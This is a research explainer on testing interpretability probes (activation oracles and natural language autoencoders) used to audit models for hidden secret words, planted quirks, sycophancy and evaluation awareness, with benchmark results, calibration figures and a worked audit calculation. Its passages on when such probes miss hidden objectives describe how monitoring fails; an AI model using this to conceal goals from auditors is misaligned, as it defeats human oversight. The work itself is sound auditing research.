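No single test catches every way a natural-language probe can fail. Activation oracles can often name a word a model is hiding, but one oracle gave almost the same verdicts on maths problems whether or not the problems were missing information. The plan below combines checks that different groups have mostly run separately.

| Test | Failure it catches | Result that counts against the probe |
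|---|---|---|
| 1. Give a model the text but no activation | The text alone gives the answer | The text-only reader does as well or better |
| 2. Remove the activation, or swap in one from another text | The verbalizer answers from the question or its own knowledge | The answers stay the same |
| 3. Use a target that has learned different facts from the verbalizer | The verbalizer supplies facts itself | The answers match the verbalizer's facts |
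| 4. Compare models that have a known secret with matched models that lack it | Missed secrets and false alarms | The probe names the secret about as often in both |
| 5. Check claims one at a time, grouped by how specific they are | Invented details, or claims too vague to check | Specific claims are mostly false or very rare |
| 6. Reword the question | The wording determines the answer | The verdict changes although the activation has not |
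| 7. For a causal claim, change the activation or the prompt | The state exists but has no effect | Behaviour stays the same, or a control change has the same effect |

The order of the tests matters because early results affect how to interpret later ones. If a text-only reader does as well as the probe, the probe's high share of true claims is not evidence that it reads anything from the target. The intervention comes last because it takes the most work and only causal claims need it.

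The plan leaves out the reconstruction score of an NLA. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that no such score can guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly. If the verbalizer swapped the words "apples" and "marbles" and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would stay the same, but readers would learn the wrong thing. In the NLAs that people actually train, better reconstruction may still tend to come with descriptions that people understand correctly.

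### Removing and swapping activations

Text-only readers have already matched verbalizers on simple facts about the input, so Bauer and colleagues advise choosing tasks that are hard for a text-only reader but that a good oracle could plausibly solve. Suitable tasks vary by target. Bazzani and Mossing recommend checking that each new target can't reliably report the property when asked. For example, their test on the period of a book suits Qwen3-8B much better than Claude Opus 4.8.

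The simplest version of the second test is to ask the verbalizer the same question without an activation. Sometimes a limit on its accuracy can be worked out without running the test. If an oracle has to name one of 20 secret words without an activation, its input is the same for all 20 models, so it can be right at most one time in 20 overall. No such limit applies to questions about topics that Qwen models censor, and on those *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the answers revealed more without activations.

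A verbalizer may behave oddly without an activation because it has always trained with one. Giving it an activation from another text avoids this problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a related control for people or models that read the descriptions. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of a conversation, then edited it into up to eight false rivals, each with one or two claims changed. A judge read the autoencoder's description of an activation from the conversation and tried to pick the true account. The score is the share of rivals that the judge ranked below the true account, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

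The judge then repeated the task with a description from a different conversation. For Qwen2.5 7B, it still scored 0.563, probably because the true account can stand out when all the others are edits of it. With the right description it scored 0.615. The paper measures how much of the possible improvement the description provides:

gain = (score with the right description − score with the wrong one) / (1 − score with the wrong one)

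This is 12% (0.052/0.437) for Qwen and about 26% for Gemma 3 12B. The same judge gained 99.7% when it read Qwen's conversations instead of the descriptions, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had kept only rivals that another model rejected when reading the same conversation.

The descriptions did much better when the false accounts came from other conversations, with the judge scoring 0.857 for Qwen. The descriptions therefore identify the conversation but convey few of its details. A swap with an unrelated text would have made this NLA look good, so the control has to come from a closely matched text, like the pairs about Alice, Bob and the book that Lek and colleagues used.

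An activation oracle for Gemma gained 19% on the same task. It could probably do better, because its only instruction was "Describe this text." and the activation came from a layer it had not trained on.

Li and colleagues ran the third test with invented facts about people. It is worth running in both directions, as they did, because a verbalizer should not be able to report a fact that only it has learned.

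### Models with a known secret

For a model with a secret, a model that went through the same training with a different secret is a better control than the untouched original, because fine-tuning of any kind changes the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* compared 20 Taboo models in this way, counting how often the descriptions of each one named the other models' words. The comparison showed that the hits on "book" meant little.

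Szablewski and colleagues took further precautions with their 61 models. They trained models with the same quirk until nearly all of them showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference version's. Otherwise, a probe might seem to work better on one model only because that model's quirk was stronger. They also had an investigator look for the quirk in ordinary outputs, without any probe. The quirk was too obvious in the outputs of some models with a fixation on submarines, so the researchers left those models out of the main results.

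A probe should be tested on more than one kind of model organism, because the training method used to instill a quirk affects how easy the quirk is to find, and the method that makes it easiest to find varies by quirk. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including models that learned the quirk by imitating another model. Such models are cheap to make and give a harder test. An oracle identified the quirk only 5.6% of the time when the imitated model had learned it through preference training, and 28.9% of the time when the imitated model had learned it from example conversations. Most of the strong results depended on comparing the model with its original version, so an auditor who doesn't have the original should test the probe without it.

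A test on model organisms should count misses as well as false alarms. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time for models that had trained only on the game and gave hints about their word. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret, and to 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. A linear probe identified the hidden word almost perfectly, though it may have done so partly by recognising the individual fine-tuned models. A verbalizer's failure to report a secret is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, especially if the verbalizer was trained on the model under audit.

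### Single claims and reworded questions

An average accuracy over all claims hides the difference between themes, which NLAs often get right, and names or quotations, which they usually get wrong. Accuracy also improves when a probe's descriptions make weaker claims. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones throughout NLA training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. When they added this reward only for a final 50 steps, checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA became worse at detecting injected concepts.

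Oracles can be vague even without such a reward. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that questions about the target's doubts often got the answer "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits most maths problems. Researchers can catch such answers by checking each claim against several other texts of the same kind and giving no credit for claims that fit them all. Where possible, it also helps to use texts made from templates, as Dingeto did, because the researcher knows exactly which details the activation could contain.

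Rewording matters most for questions that offer a choice. Donnelly and colleagues asked their oracle whether the target believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then reversed the options and averaged the two results, because a model may favour whichever option comes last. They also tried the question with and without an instruction to answer in one word. For yes-or-no questions, Bauer and colleagues recommend AUROC over accuracy because it changes less with the wording and is unaffected by an oracle's tendency to say "No". An NLA receives no question, but an auditor can sample several descriptions of the same activation and see which claims recur.

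A claim that passes all these tests may still be wrong about causes. The steering and prompt-editing experiments described earlier are the right way to check this, with a random vector or an irrelevant edit as the control.

### AObench

Bauer and colleagues built AObench because no comprehensive test suite for activation oracles existed. It has 11 tasks.

| Task | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|
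| Activation sensitivity | Give different answers for identical tokens from different contexts |
| Missing information | Notice that a problem lacks a fact the target needs |
| Sycophancy | Detect that the target is giving in to the user |
| Taboo | Name the secret word |
| Persona | Answer questions about the target's hidden instructions |
| MMLU prediction | Predict the answer the target would give if interrupted while reasoning |
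| Number prediction | Give the numbers in a calculation |
| Backtracking | Predict whether the target is about to revise its reasoning |
| Hallucination | Avoid details that the context does not support |
| Problem domain | Get the general subject right |
| Vagueness | Describe the reasoning in concrete terms that could be shown to be false |

Several of these tasks limit text inversion because the answer does not appear near the activations. Activation sensitivity does this best, since an oracle that only recovers the tokens it was given must answer the same way in every context. In other tasks, an oracle could still recover a calculation from its activations and read off the numbers, or reconstruct an MMLU question and solve it. The benchmark therefore reduces the need for a text-only reader but doesn't remove it.

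To test for vagueness, a language model judges whether the oracle's description is specific to the problem and makes claims that could be false. The overall hallucination score averages four tasks: hallucination, problem domain, missing information and number prediction. It therefore partly measures how much an oracle knows, not only how often it makes things up. For example, an oracle loses points on problem domain if it confuses a problem about ice cubes with one about hen houses.

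Current oracles do poorly on specificity. On a scale where chance is zero, the original recipe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.076. The improved recipe scored 0.205, less than half its overall score of 0.435. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucination decreased roughly in proportion to the number of activations they supplied, and they use at least 20 tokens by default. They caution that the judges are noisy and that someone should read each new oracle's answers. Because they developed the recipe and the benchmark together, a test by another group would be more convincing.

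### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tested five ways of attaching a confidence to an oracle's answer, using four oracles and the secret-word game. Twenty words, 100 prompts to the target and three questions to the oracle gave 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The methods are as follows:

- **Listed candidates:** the oracle assigns a probability to each of the 20 words, and the likeliest word is the answer.
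- **Agreement:** the oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and the confidence is the share of the most common answer.
- **Answer probability:** the confidence is the probability the oracle gave to the word it wrote.
- **Fixed labels:** the confidence is the probability of "very high" among five labels.
- **Written number:** the oracle rates its confidence from 0 to 100.

They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

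calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Zero is perfect. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The table gives the range across the four oracles, with agreement at its default setting.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed candidates | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.92–0.96 |
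| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Fixed labels | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.40–0.53 |

The number an oracle writes is useless for judging whether its answer is right. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right in 22% of cases. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B wrote higher numbers on average when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

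Every oracle does best when it is given the list of candidate words. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words; the oracle wrote something like "secret" or "password", or nothing. When the same oracle had to score the list, it found the right word in 32% to 48% of these cases, so it had more information than its written answer conveyed. The more confident half of its answers from the list were right at least 90% of the time.

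Without a list, agreement among samples is the most dependable choice, because its worst calibration error across the four oracles is the lowest of any free-text method. Five secret words with known answers are enough to tune the amount of randomness. Bauer and colleagues used agreement as a filter on the same game. Keeping only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on raised their oracle's accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but discarded about 80% of the cases. Agreement can't catch an error that the verbalizer makes consistently, such as naming "book" for every model.

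These figures are probably optimistic for a real audit. For three of the four oracles, the researchers chose the layer where the oracle named the words most accurately, which nobody can do without knowing the secret. The choice made a large difference for Qwen3.6-27B, where accuracy was 41% at three quarters of the model's depth and 6% at half. Accuracy also varied widely between words. With the agreement method, the oracle for Qwen3-8B was right 83% of the time about "moon" and 12% about "rock", so a confidence that is well calibrated on known secrets may be badly off for a new one. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech acknowledge that an auditor looking for an unknown objective has neither a list nor labelled examples. They suggest using the confidence only to decide which answers to check first.

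### An invented audit

The following example uses invented numbers to show what such tests are worth to an auditor. Suppose that a probe names a certain secret in 60% of the models that have it and in 5% of matched models that don't. The likelihood ratio is

0.60 / 0.05 = 12

so a positive reading is 12 times as likely from a model with the secret. Suppose also that, before using the probe, the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the secret. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have it and 60 of those would give a positive reading. Of the 900 without it, 45 would. The chance that a model with a positive reading has the secret is therefore

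60 / (60 + 45) = 57%

This is a good reason to investigate further, but not enough to conclude that the model has the secret. A negative reading would lower the probability only from 10% to about 4.5%, because the probe misses 40% of real cases.

Now suppose the false-positive rate is 20%. The likelihood ratio falls to 3, and 180 of the 900 models without the secret give a positive reading. The probability after a positive reading is then

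60 / (60 + 180) = 25%

An auditor needs many control models to tell these two situations apart. One false alarm among 20 matched models gives an estimate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. With five false alarms among 100 models, the interval narrows to 1.6% to 11%, but the probability after a positive reading could still be anywhere from 37% to 80%.

Repeating the reading helps less than it seems to. Two independent positive readings would raise the probability to 94%, but readings by the same verbalizer aren't independent, because whatever caused one false alarm may well cause another. False alarms are also more likely when an auditor checks the descriptions for anything suspicious than for one particular secret. If there are 20 possible secrets, each with an independent 5% false-alarm rate, a model with none of them would produce at least one false alarm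 64% of the time.

The 60% detection rate may also be wrong for the model being audited. If the probe finds secrets planted by ordinary fine-tuning 60% of the time but finds a naturally acquired one only 15% of the time, the likelihood ratio is again 3 and the probability is 25%, even with the original false-positive rate. Szablewski and colleagues found differences between training methods that make a drop of that size plausible.
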